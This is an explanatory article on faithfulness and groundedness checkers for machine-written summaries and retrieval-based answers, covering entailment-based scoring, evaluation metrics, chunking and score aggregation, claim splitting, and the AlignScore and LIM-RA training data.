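# Faithfulness and groundedness checkers for summaries and retrieval-based answers

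## What a faithfulness checker decides and how it is scored

A faithfulness checker is a model that reads a source document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. The claim is usually one sentence that a language model wrote from the document, such as a line of a summary. Language models that write from a source sometimes distort it or add to it, an error called hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave annotators 500 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries by four systems of the time. The annotators found unsupported material in more than 70% of each system's summaries.

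Checkers perform the same task in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. The fetched passages serve as the source document, and people tend to say "groundedness" rather than "faithfulness".

A checker gives each claim a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels the claim supported if the score is above a threshold and unsupported if it is below. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of the main small checkers, sets the threshold at 0.5. When search has returned several passages, the checker scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score. One supporting passage is therefore enough, but a claim that needs two passages together to support it can fail.

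*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) supplied the usual test for what "supports" means. A text P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines its checker's task in nearly the same words. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph never mentions his age, but the reader can calculate it from the dates. Nobody can test the bare sentence "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which date the speaker has in mind. Rashkin and colleagues therefore judge a sentence's meaning with such details spelled out, and some checking systems begin by rewriting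 each claim so that it stands alone, a step known as decontextualisation.

It is less clear how much inference the reader may do. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' harder cases, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the figures all refer to the cinema versions. The definition doesn't specify how confident the reader must be, so two careful people can disagree here without either having misread anything.

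### Support and truth

If the Harrison paragraph misprinted the album's release year as 1969 instead of 1968, a checker that works properly would accept 1969 as faithful, though false, and reject the correct year. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, distinguish their task from fact checking in the same way, since a claim can agree with a source that is wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose this relative standard for *FActScore*, a method for scoring biographies written by language models. Because sources can conflict, they check whether a claim is supported by a source that the user has reason to trust.

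Summaries sometimes contain claims that are true but unfaithful. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one article covered Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and one system's summary correctly put it in 2016. Journalists add facts too, and 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists contained something the article did not. Maynez and colleagues defend such additions as long as they are true. But they found that over 90% of the material the systems added was wrong, which is a good practical reason for a checker to be strict. That reason weakens as models learn more about the world. The one pretrained system that the annotators checked already added true background more often than the rest, and a checker flags true additions as well as invented ones.

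A faithfulness score doesn't measure how useful a summary is. A system that copied the first sentence of each article would get a perfect score, because an article always supports its own first sentence.

Most checkers label a claim unsupported whether the document contradicts it or leaves it open. The "according to" test doesn't separate these cases, since the reader couldn't affirm the claim in either. *MiniCheck* drops the separate label for contradictions because outright contradictions are rare in its test data. Leaving out the distinction seems to make little difference to performance. When Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) added a contradiction score to the support score in *SummaC*, their checker's results changed by at most one percentage point.

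Contradicted claims are also hard to separate from claims the source doesn't mention. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from biographies by Perplexity AI, a search-based answering service. They classed about a quarter as contradicted by the Wikipedia page as a whole, often only because the page didn't mention them. For example, one biography listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's films, but her page did not mention it. Whether an omission counts as a contradiction depends on how complete one expects the source to be. Merging the two verdicts avoids that question, but then the user can't tell whether the model reversed a fact or invented one.

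### Entailment models, checkers and judges

Most checkers derive from entailment models, also known as natural language inference (NLI) models. An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns probabilities to three answers: the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which the source has two sentences, "The Knicks beat the Rockets" and "The fans were excited", and the summary says the Knicks beat the Bucks. The model assigns 0.90 to contradiction and 0.03 to implication for the first sentence, and 0.90 to neither and 0.08 to implication for the second. The highest implication score from either sentence is 0.08, so the summary fails.

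Here, a checker is a model trained only to decide whether a document supports a claim. It is small, typically well under a billion parameters, and produces one score for each pair of document and claim. The alternative is a judge, a general large language model that is given the document and the claim in a prompt and asked whether the document supports the claim. A judge needs no special training and can explain its answer, but it costs much more per verdict, and the total cost rises quickly when there are many claims to check.

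Min and colleagues had language models write short biographies and split each one into atomic facts, statements that carry a single piece of information. Sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A biography of 110 to 150 words yielded between 26 and 41 atomic facts. *MiniCheck* calculates that comparing each fact with five retrieved passages takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

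Human annotation cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography. *MiniCheck* puts the cost of checking a test set of 13,000 claims at $107 with GPT-4, at 2024 prices, and at $0.24 with its own 770-million-parameter checker. If the texts were of similar length, checking one biography would cost between one and two dollars with GPT-4 and less than a cent with the smaller checker. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks checkers and judges together, warns that verifying a response with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as writing it. That is affordable for an occasional audit, but mostly not for a service that checks every answer before showing it.

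### Scoring a checker

Researchers measure a checker by running it on claims that people have already labelled. In an invented example, the test set has 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and the checker passes 810 of the supported claims and catches 60 of the unsupported ones.

| | Checker answers "supported" | Checker answers "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| 900 supported claims | 810 | 90 |
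| 100 unsupported claims | 40 | 60 |

Plain accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, which here is (810 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.87. A program that answered "supported" every time would score higher, at 0.90.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It averages the true positive rate, which is the share of supported claims that the checker passes (810 / 900 = 0.90), and the true negative rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that it catches (60 / 100 = 0.60). The checker scores 0.75. The program that always answers "supported" has rates of 1 and 0, so it scores 0.50, no better than random guessing. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for this reason. The share of supported summaries in the six datasets they gathered ranged from about 6% to 91%, so plain accuracy scores would not have been comparable across datasets.

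Balanced accuracy doesn't show how often a checker's flags are right, which also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 however common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 150 claims, and 60 of those flags (40%) are right. If only 20 are unsupported, it raises 98 false alarms and 12 correct flags, so 11% of its flags are right.

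Macro F1 does reflect the change. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a verdict's uses that are correct, and recall, the share of the claims deserving that verdict that receive it. For "supported", precision is 810 / 850, or 0.95, and recall is 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.93. For "unsupported", precision is 0.40 and recall is 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.48. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, which is about 0.70 here and falls to 0.56 when errors become rarer. Because it depends on the share of errors, macro F1 is closer to what a user experiences, but scores from test sets with different shares of errors are not comparable.

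All these numbers depend on the threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but raises more false alarms, and papers differ in how they choose it. Laban and colleagues pick the best threshold for each dataset using a portion they set aside. Lei and colleagues also tune it for each dataset, arguing that commercial detection services now let customers do so. *MiniCheck* keeps it at 0.5 for every dataset, to imitate use on new kinds of text that nobody has labeled. Tuning makes the test slightly easier, although *MiniCheck* reports that the difference is small because most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1.

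AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the share of unsupported claims wrongly passed, at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of faithfulness metrics across many datasets, recommends AUC over correlations with human ratings. AUC compares checkers without fixing a threshold, but a user still has to choose one. A checker that gave every supported claim 0.4 and every unsupported claim 0.3 would have a perfect AUC, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would reject every claim. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) examines this gap between AUC and accuracy on the *TRUE* datasets.

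### Why the earlier metrics fell short

Before there were checkers, researchers scored summaries by word overlap. ROUGE, the standard measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It does not use the source document. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues gave the politician Goldsmith the wrong first name and described him as leader of the wrong party and as already elected mayor. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on single words, against 50.0 for a summary whose only error was to call him a former candidate. Over the whole sample, the rank correlation between ROUGE and human judgements of faithfulness was no higher than 0.20. The correlation was 0.19 for BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, and 0.43 for an entailment model.

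Question-answering metrics check a summary against its source by comparing their answers to the same questions, which should be similar if the summary is faithful. In the method of Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, a program picks phrases from the summary, writes a question for each, answers it from the source and compares the answers. In the basketball example, the question is whom the Knicks beat, and "the Rockets" does not match "the Bucks". Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions drawn from the source to test whether the summary leaves out anything important. Fabbri and colleagues then tuned every component and raised balanced accuracy on Laban and colleagues' six datasets from QuestEval's 68.2% to 77.8%. The method was still fragile, as changing only the question writer could lower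 the score by ten points. It was also slow, with QuestEval processing 23 documents a minute compared with over 400 for Laban and colleagues' entailment method. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found a more basic problem, which is that questions written from an unfaithful summary inherit its errors. If the summary wrongly adds "for the past 15 years", the program asks what the writer has been collecting for 15 years, the source has no answer, and the correct phrase "matchbox labels" is marked as an error. Using questions written by people did not fix this, and simple word matching located errors better. Kamoi and colleagues advised a return to entailment.

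Entailment models had also performed poorly by then. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on a standard entailment dataset and tested it on summary sentences paired with whole articles. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above guessing. *Falsesum* (2022) recounts an earlier attempt to pick the best of several candidate summaries by entailment score, which did not reduce errors. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores helped slightly. Using them to choose among four systems' summaries raised the faithful share to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. Kryściński and colleagues trained another model, FactCC, on the task itself, using article sentences in which a program had swapped names and numbers or inserted negations. It reached 74% on the same test. *Falsesum* objects that errors made by rule are less varied than the ones summarisation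 systems make. Laban and colleagues attributed the entailment models' poor results to the length of the input, because entailment datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, while the models were being given entire articles. In their example, a model that read a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of support at 0.91, although nothing in the document backed the last sentence. When that sentence was compared with each of the document's sentences separately, it never scored above 0.04.

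## Splitting the text and combining the scores

Comparing sentences one pair at a time avoids the length problem, but it produces a table of scores instead of a verdict. A checker that works on pieces of text needs rules for splitting the texts and combining the scores. The usual pipeline splits the source document into chunks and the output into claims, scores every claim against every chunk, and keeps each claim's best score. If the user wants one verdict on the whole output, a last step combines the best scores.

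Let s(i, j) be the score of claim j against chunk i. With K chunks and N claims the checker runs K × N times, and the best score for claim j is

M(j) = max { s(1, j), s(2, j), …, s(K, j) }

Taking the maximum score across chunks makes sense because most of a document has nothing to do with any given claim. Averaging would lower the score of a claim stated outright in only one chunk. But taking the maximum assumes that a single chunk contains all the evidence a claim needs.

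### SummaC's score matrix

The checkers that Laban and colleagues built in *SummaC* use single sentences on both sides. In their example of a summary whose last sentence has no support, the document has four sentences and the summary three. The entailment model gives these probabilities that the document sentence implies the summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
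|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC is called zero-shot because it needs no training beyond the entailment model's own. It averages the columns' highest values (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04), which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

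Entailment models produce outliers, and a single outlier in a column can decide a sentence's score. The convolution version of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It sorts the column's values into bins of equal width and counts the values in each. With five bins, the first summary sentence has the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two values lie below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The real system uses 50 bins. It multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results to get the sentence's score, then averages the sentence scores as before. Because it has so few weights to learn, 10,000 of the artificially altered summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had made for FactCC were enough to train it.

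On Laban and colleagues' six datasets, the convolution version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 72.1% for the zero-shot version. But the advantage depends on tuning. *MiniCheck* tested both on LLM-AggreFact, its collection of human-labelled claims. With the threshold fixed at the middle of each checker's range, the zero-shot version scored higher, at 67.9% against 62.1%. With a threshold tuned for each dataset, the convolution version led by 71.3% to 70.4%. The convolution version is also harder to interpret, because the counts no longer show which document sentence supported the claim.

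### How large the pieces should be

Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces being compared. With an entailment model trained on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, the zero-shot version scored 56.4% when it compared the whole document with the whole summary. When it compared each summary sentence with parts of the document, it scored 65.2% using paragraphs, 71.2% using two-sentence blocks and 70.3% using single sentences. They recommend splitting both the document and the summary into single sentences.

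But adding VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, to the entailment model's training removed the benefit of cutting up the document. Comparing each summary sentence with the whole document scored 73.1%, and comparing it with single document sentences scored 72.1%. So the early entailment models failed on long inputs partly because of their training, and a better-trained model can read longer passages. Cutting the document more finely than the summary worked badly with both models, because a single document sentence rarely supports a three-sentence summary. That setup scored 58.7% with the first model and 68.4% with the second.

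Laban and colleagues acknowledge that single source sentences can also provide too little evidence, because summaries often fuse two of them into one. An entailment model given only one of the two can't confirm the result. When *MiniCheck* tested SummaC, it used paragraphs instead of document sentences, because most claims in its test data draw on several sentences. This improved the results and saved time.

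Later checkers use chunks of several hundred words. AlignScore, a 355-million-parameter checker from 2023 trained on data from seven existing language tasks, cuts the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 tokens (strings between spaces, so roughly words). According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore then splits the output into sentences, scores each one against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. Zero-shot SummaC uses the same steps with smaller pieces of source.

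Chunk size depends mostly on how much text the underlying model can process at once. MiniCheck-FT5, the 770-million-parameter checker, takes 500 words at a time. Average document length in LLM-AggreFact ranges from about 100 words to more than 1,800, depending on the dataset, so some claims need one comparison and others need about four.

### Mean, minimum or all

There are three common ways to turn the best scores of N claims into a result for the whole output. The mean is

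S = [ M(1) + M(2) + … + M(N) ] / N

and the minimum is

S = min { M(1), M(2), …, M(N) }

Under the "all must pass" rule, the output counts as supported only if every M(j) is above the threshold. This gives the same verdict as comparing the minimum score with that threshold, but it also works with judges that answer only yes or no. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), a study of how far users can trust checkers and judges, applies the rule to whole responses.

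An invented example shows how the rules differ. A newspaper article about a new footbridge is long enough to fill three chunks. The first reports that the council approved the bridge on Monday. The second says that Hallam Civil will build the bridge, and the third that Hallam Civil paid a safety fine in 2021. A language model summarises the article in two sentences: "The council approved the bridge on Monday. Hallam Civil, which will build the bridge, paid a safety fine in 2021." The checker returns these scores:

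| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Chunk 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Best chunk | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The mean of the best scores is (0.92 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.685, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5. The minimum is 0.45, so the summary fails under either of the stricter rules.

The article does support the second sentence, so the mean gives the right verdict here, but only by luck. The first sentence's high score offset the second's low one. If the model had made up the fine and the second sentence had also scored 0.45, the mean would still have been 0.685 and the summary would have passed. An average can hide one bad sentence among several good ones, and adding more good sentences makes this worse. A strict rule avoids this, but it rejects an accurate summary whenever the checker underrates a single sentence.

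Laban and colleagues compared ways of combining scores in the zero-shot version of SummaC. They took the maximum over document sentences for each summary sentence, then combined the results across the summary. Averaging gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 68.8% for the minimum and 69.1% for the maximum. Surprisingly, the minimum did no better than the maximum, which considers only the best sentence in the summary. This is probably because a single sentence that the entailment model wrongly scores low can determine the score for the whole summary. Taking the minimum would hurt a more accurate checker less. Users who want to know which sentence is wrong can read the sentence scores individually, and most recent test sets label sentences separately for the same reason.

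### What chunking loses

None of these rules corrects the second column of the table. No single chunk supports the sentence about Hallam Civil, because half the evidence is in chunk two and half is in chunk three, and the checker never processes both halves together.

Godbole and Jia measured how often this matters. They used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter relative of MiniCheck-FT5 that can read a long document whole. They ran it once on whole documents and once on the same documents cut into 500-token chunks, keeping the best chunk's verdict. Any difference in the verdicts therefore came from the chunking. They report results for documents of more than 500 words in 12 datasets.

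With chunking, the checker labeled fewer claims as supported in all 12 datasets, by about 6 percentage points on average. The true positive rate fell in every dataset, so the checker wrongly flagged more supported claims. The true negative rate rose or stayed level. One plausible reason for the rise is that each chunk has fewer of the scattered words and names that make a false claim look familiar in a long document.

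Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, balanced accuracy often barely changed. On summaries of media interviews, the true positive rate dropped from 91.6% to 83.8%, but balanced accuracy only fell from 72.1% to 72.0%. The worst case was WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web articles they cite. The true positive rate fell from 84.4% to 63.3%, so the chunked checker rejected more than a third of the supported claims, and balanced accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.9%. The loss depends on whether the evidence for a claim is spread out, and document length alone doesn't explain it. WiCE documents average over 1,600 words, but those in another dataset, ClaimVerify, are longer still, and chunking changed almost nothing there.

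To find the claims at risk, Godbole and Jia devised a measure they call R2-diff. It builds on ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in a given text:

R2-diff = ROUGE-2(whole document, claim) − max over chunks of ROUGE-2(chunk, claim)

The sentence about Hallam Civil has 13 words, which make 12 pairs of adjacent words. Suppose chunk two says "Hallam Civil will build the bridge", chunk three says "Hallam Civil paid a safety fine in 2021", and no other pairs match. Chunk two contains four of the 12 pairs and chunk three contains six. Both contain "Hallam Civil", so the whole document contains nine different matching pairs. R2-diff is 9/12 − 6/12 = 0.25. It would be zero if one chunk contained every matching pair.

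When R2-diff was above zero, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims in 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. When R2-diff was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed in 9 of the 11 datasets, and Godbole and Jia attribute these changes to noise. R2-diff takes little compute because it only counts words, but it misses claims that paraphrase their evidence. For example, a summary saying "the builder has a poor safety record" might share no word pairs with either chunk and so get an R2-diff of zero.

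*MiniCheck* suggests joining several documents when no single one supports a claim, but its test data did not require this. Godbole and Jia's results show that the same problem can arise within a single document once a checker splits it. They advise developers to build checkers that read the whole source where possible. Some sources will always be too long for that, and users should then expect more false alarms on sentences that combine distant parts of the source, as a good summary ought to do.

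### Splitting claims into atomic facts

Claims can also be split into atomic facts. A language model can split the sentence about Hallam Civil into "Hallam Civil will build the bridge" and "Hallam Civil paid a safety fine in 2021". Chunk two supports one of these facts and chunk three supports the other, so the sentence passes even though no single chunk supports all of it.

This works because the sentence names the company. If the sentence had been "The company that will build the bridge paid a safety fine in 2021", splitting would produce "A company will build the bridge" and "The company paid a safety fine in 2021". Checking the claim about the fine would still require chunk two to identify the company. Splitting helps with sentences that list several facts, but not with multi-hop claims, where verifying even one fact requires joining statements.

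*MiniCheck* tested whether splitting improves verdicts. A prompted language model divided each claim into atomic facts, typically two to four. The checker scored each fact against the document, and the claim passed only if all its facts did. *MiniCheck* also tested decontextualisation, in which GPT-4 used the preceding sentences to rewrite claims from seven of the ten datasets. Between 11% and 57% of the claims changed, depending on the dataset.

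Si, Wang and colleagues repeated both tests on ten newer and older models in *FaithLens* (December 2025). The paper also introduces an 8-billion-parameter checker that explains its verdicts. They used GPT-4.1 to split and rewrite the claims, and tested on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, a set of multi-hop claims. The table shows some of the changes from both studies, in percentage points of balanced accuracy for *MiniCheck* and macro F1 for *FaithLens*.

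| Study | Model | Change from splitting | Change from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck* | GPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| *MiniCheck* | SummaC, zero-shot | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| *MiniCheck* | SummaC, convolution | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| *MiniCheck* | AlignScore | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| *MiniCheck* | MiniCheck-FT5 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Si and colleagues | GPT-4o | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Si and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
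| Si and colleagues | AlignScore | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Si and colleagues | MiniCheck, 7B version | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Si and colleagues | FaithLens | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Splitting raised scores for nine of Si and colleagues' ten models, but never by more than half a point. Splitting also multiplies the work by the number of facts. *MiniCheck* reports that it increases time and cost two to four times, and the paper's GPT-4 bill roughly doubled, to $212. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

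One reason for the small changes may be that the "all must pass" rule gets stricter as a sentence is split into more facts. Suppose a checker passes 90% of supported facts and its mistakes are independent. A fully supported sentence with three facts passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Splitting has to improve the verdicts on individual facts enough to make up for this. Splitting also gives the checker more chances to catch an unsupported claim, and balanced accuracy may hide the trade-off between catching more of these claims and rejecting more supported sentences, as it did with chunking.

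AlignScore's balanced accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.6% on AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, while its gains and losses on the other nine datasets almost cancelled out. Zero-shot SummaC also gained 11 points on AggreFact-CNN. This is the only dataset where the "claim" is a whole summary of about three sentences, and AlignScore and SummaC normally average over sentences. Splitting replaced that average with a strict rule, so much of the gain probably came from the change of rule rather than the size of the facts. MiniCheck-FT5, which doesn't average over sentences, lost four points on the same summaries.

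Rewriting made even less difference. *MiniCheck* suggests that models can resolve a pronoun like "he" well enough when the document is already about the right person. But on WiCE, rewriting lowered the score of one version of MiniCheck by six points, perhaps because a rewritten claim can pick up details from the surrounding text that aren't in the cited article.

### When splitting is worth the cost

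Both studies gave the checker its evidence in advance. Splitting and rewriting sentences can help when a system has to search for evidence. A search for "He paid a fine in 2021" will find little of use until a name replaces the pronoun, and a sentence with three facts may need three searches. For these reasons, *MiniCheck* recommends both steps for retrieval, even though they did not improve its verdicts. Splitting also helps users locate errors, because a rejected atomic fact identifies the mistake more precisely than a rejected forty-word sentence.

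More recent work suggests that whether splitting helps depends on the evidence given with each claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, collected 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the few sentences in news articles that settled each one. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original rumours. Splitting improved its verdicts significantly only when each small claim came with its own marked sentences. When the prompt repeated the full evidence after every small claim, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse, and the same happened on two other datasets.

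This study concerns the truth of rumours. In its main comparison, the model also received the correct verdict on each small claim, so the result shows the best that splitting could achieve. Still, it helps explain the flat results of *MiniCheck* and Si and colleagues, which both checked each fact against the same document used for the full sentence. Akhter and colleagues also replaced the correct verdicts with ones predicted by a model. Mistakes harmed the final verdict less when the model had cautiously answered "unverified" than when it had confidently given the wrong answer.

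The best size for a claim also varies from model to model. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, took facts from the biographies used by Min and colleagues and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims of up to 16 facts. They measured how confident several language models were in judging claims of each size. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was most confident about single facts. A smaller model trained for the task was most confident about claims with four facts. Splitting everything into the smallest possible facts would therefore suit the first model but not the second.

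Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewarded it when the judging model became more confident. On claims from Perplexity AI that contained two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence also rose on ChatGPT's claims, but Lu and colleagues describe the accuracy gain as negligible. Their own figures show a loss on claims with four facts, where accuracy with retrieved evidence was 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the standard splitting prompt from *FActScore*.

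A difference in the share of true claims may explain this. Several competing methods have identical accuracy on four-fact claims, 0.835 for ChatGPT's and 0.392 for Perplexity's, as they would if they had rejected every claim. A method that accepts more claims would then score higher on Perplexity's, most of which are true, and lower on ChatGPT's, most of which are false. Balanced accuracy would have separated this effect from a real improvement.

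The largest reported benefit comes from *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims before fact-checking them. Splitting raised accuracy on all five test sets when the same 8-billion-parameter model was used to judge the claims. The gain was 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, whose claims mostly contain one fact, and 25.8 points on SciFact, whose claims often contain two or three findings in a sentence. But *CREDENCE* combines the verdicts on the individual facts by majority vote, so a sentence with two supported facts and one invented fact passes. The gain may therefore not carry over to faithfulness checking, where one invented fact is enough to make a sentence unsupported.

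Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the system left a claim with several parts whole, and the model then called it supported on evidence for only some of them. A strict rule over atomic facts should prevent this. For ordinary sentences and a source already at hand, a good checker gains too little from splitting to justify two to four times the cost. Splitting is easier to justify when sentences are dense, when the checker tends to accept partial evidence, or when each fact needs its own search.

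## AlignScore: one classifier trained on seven existing tasks

Training a checker requires pairs of documents and claims labelled with the correct verdict, and such pairs are scarce. *MiniCheck* notes that most human-labelled collections of real errors exist only for testing, because annotation is hard to scale up to the amounts that training needs. AlignScore instead reuses data collected for other tasks. Many language tasks compare two texts, and with some rewriting their data can train a checker to judge whether the first text supports the second.

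In AlignScore, this relation is called alignment. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains it for ALIGN, a sister model trained in much the same way on somewhat more data. In the paper's example, "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby" supports "I have been in the US" but not "Kentucky has the best fried chicken". The paper classes "I have been in Europe" as a contradiction, which is debatable, since someone could have been to both places.

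### Seven tasks in one format

The table lists AlignScore's seven tasks, with the conversions that Zha and colleagues describe for ALIGN.

| Task | Context | Claim | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Premise | Hypothesis | Aligned, contradicted or neutral |
| Fact verification | Evidence | Statement | Aligned, contradicted or neutral |
| Question answering | Passage | Question with an answer | Aligned or not |
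| Paraphrase | One sentence | Another sentence | Aligned or not |
| Similarity | One sentence | Another sentence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Retrieval | Candidate document | Search query | Aligned or not |
| Summarisation | Article | Summary | Aligned or not |

Entailment and fact verification need little conversion, but some of the other tasks only approximate support. The sentence about Kentucky supports the one about the US but doesn't paraphrase it, so a paraphrase dataset would label the pair "not aligned". In retrieval, the claim is a search query, often a question, which can't be true or false.

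Question-answering datasets take the most work to convert. Suppose one contains the invented article about a footbridge, the question "Who will build the bridge?" and the answer "Hallam Civil". The article becomes the context, and a language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement, "Hallam Civil will build the bridge". The context and statement are then labelled "aligned".

The training data also needs wrong answers, because a model trained only on supported claims would learn to accept everything. Multiple-choice exams include wrong answers, but many question-answering datasets give only the right one. For these datasets, AlignScore hides the right answer in the passage and has T5, a general text-generating model, answer the question from what remains. T5 might answer "the council", which gives the claim "The council will build the bridge". This claim and the original passage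 form a pair labeled "not aligned". These errors should be fairly plausible, since T5 generates an answer that suits both the question and the passage.

### The model and its score

The classifier is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. The main version has 355 million parameters. A smaller version has 125 million, and *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) still uses it to score machine-written biomedical abstracts. RoBERTa processes the context and the claim together and passes the result to three small output layers, one each for binary, three-way and graded labels.

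Zha and colleagues train ALIGN's three layers with a combined loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are:

L = L(three-way) / log 3 + L(binary) / log 2 + L(graded)

The first two terms use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A model that assigns equal probability to every label has a loss per example of log 3 with three labels and log 2 with two. Dividing by these numbers gives such a model a loss of 1 on both tasks. The graded term is the squared difference between the predicted and correct similarity.

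To score a claim, AlignScore uses only the three-way layer's probability for "aligned", then applies the rule for chunks and sentences described earlier. The binary and graded examples affect the score only by changing the RoBERTa model that all three layers share.

The full training set has 4.7 million examples, with at most 500,000 from any one dataset, and training took five days on eight GPUs. Zha and colleagues used the smaller version of ALIGN to measure how much the variety of tasks contributes. It averaged 64.0 across tests of six tasks when trained on entailment data alone, and 82.5 when trained on all the data. Much of the rise came from tasks the model had newly learned. Adding the question-answering data, for example, raised the question-answering score from 51.8 to 78.2. On entailment, which is close to faithfulness checking, its score rose only from 69.0 to 70.9 over the whole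 experiment. Removing the synthetic examples, which include the manufactured wrong answers, slightly raised the overall average to 82.9.

AlignScore's own tests covered 22 datasets, 19 of them new to the model, according to the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024). Wang and colleagues ran it on the 11 datasets of *TRUE*, where its AUC averaged 86.2, or 82.0 without the three datasets that also supply some of its training data.

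### LIM-RA: a tenth of the data, cleaned

Wang and colleagues at Amazon asked whether AlignScore needs all 4.7 million training examples. After finding several faults in the data, they retrained the model as LIM-RA ("Less Is More for Robust AlignScore").

The worst fault was that many of the answers meant to be wrong were correct. If "Hallam Civil" is hidden in one sentence, T5 can still guess it when the rest of the article reveals it, and T5 may also produce a near match such as "the firm Hallam Civil". A supported claim is then labelled "not aligned" in the training set, which teaches the model to reject correct claims. Wang and colleagues compared each manufactured answer with the true one using Sentence-BERT, a model that measures similarity of meaning. They discarded answers that were too similar, using a threshold of 0.85 and some additional rules.

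They also found that the statements rewritten from questions and answers were of poor quality. Joining the question and answer ("Who will build the bridge? Hallam Civil") worked better, and having a newer language model rewrite them brought no improvement. They kept only contexts shorter than 512 tokens, because the model cuts off anything longer and may lose the sentence that justifies the label "aligned". Finally, they removed four datasets that did not improve results, including the only retrieval dataset in ALIGN's data, MS MARCO, and the only summarisation dataset, WikiHow. LIM-RA therefore probably learned to check summaries without any summarisation data.

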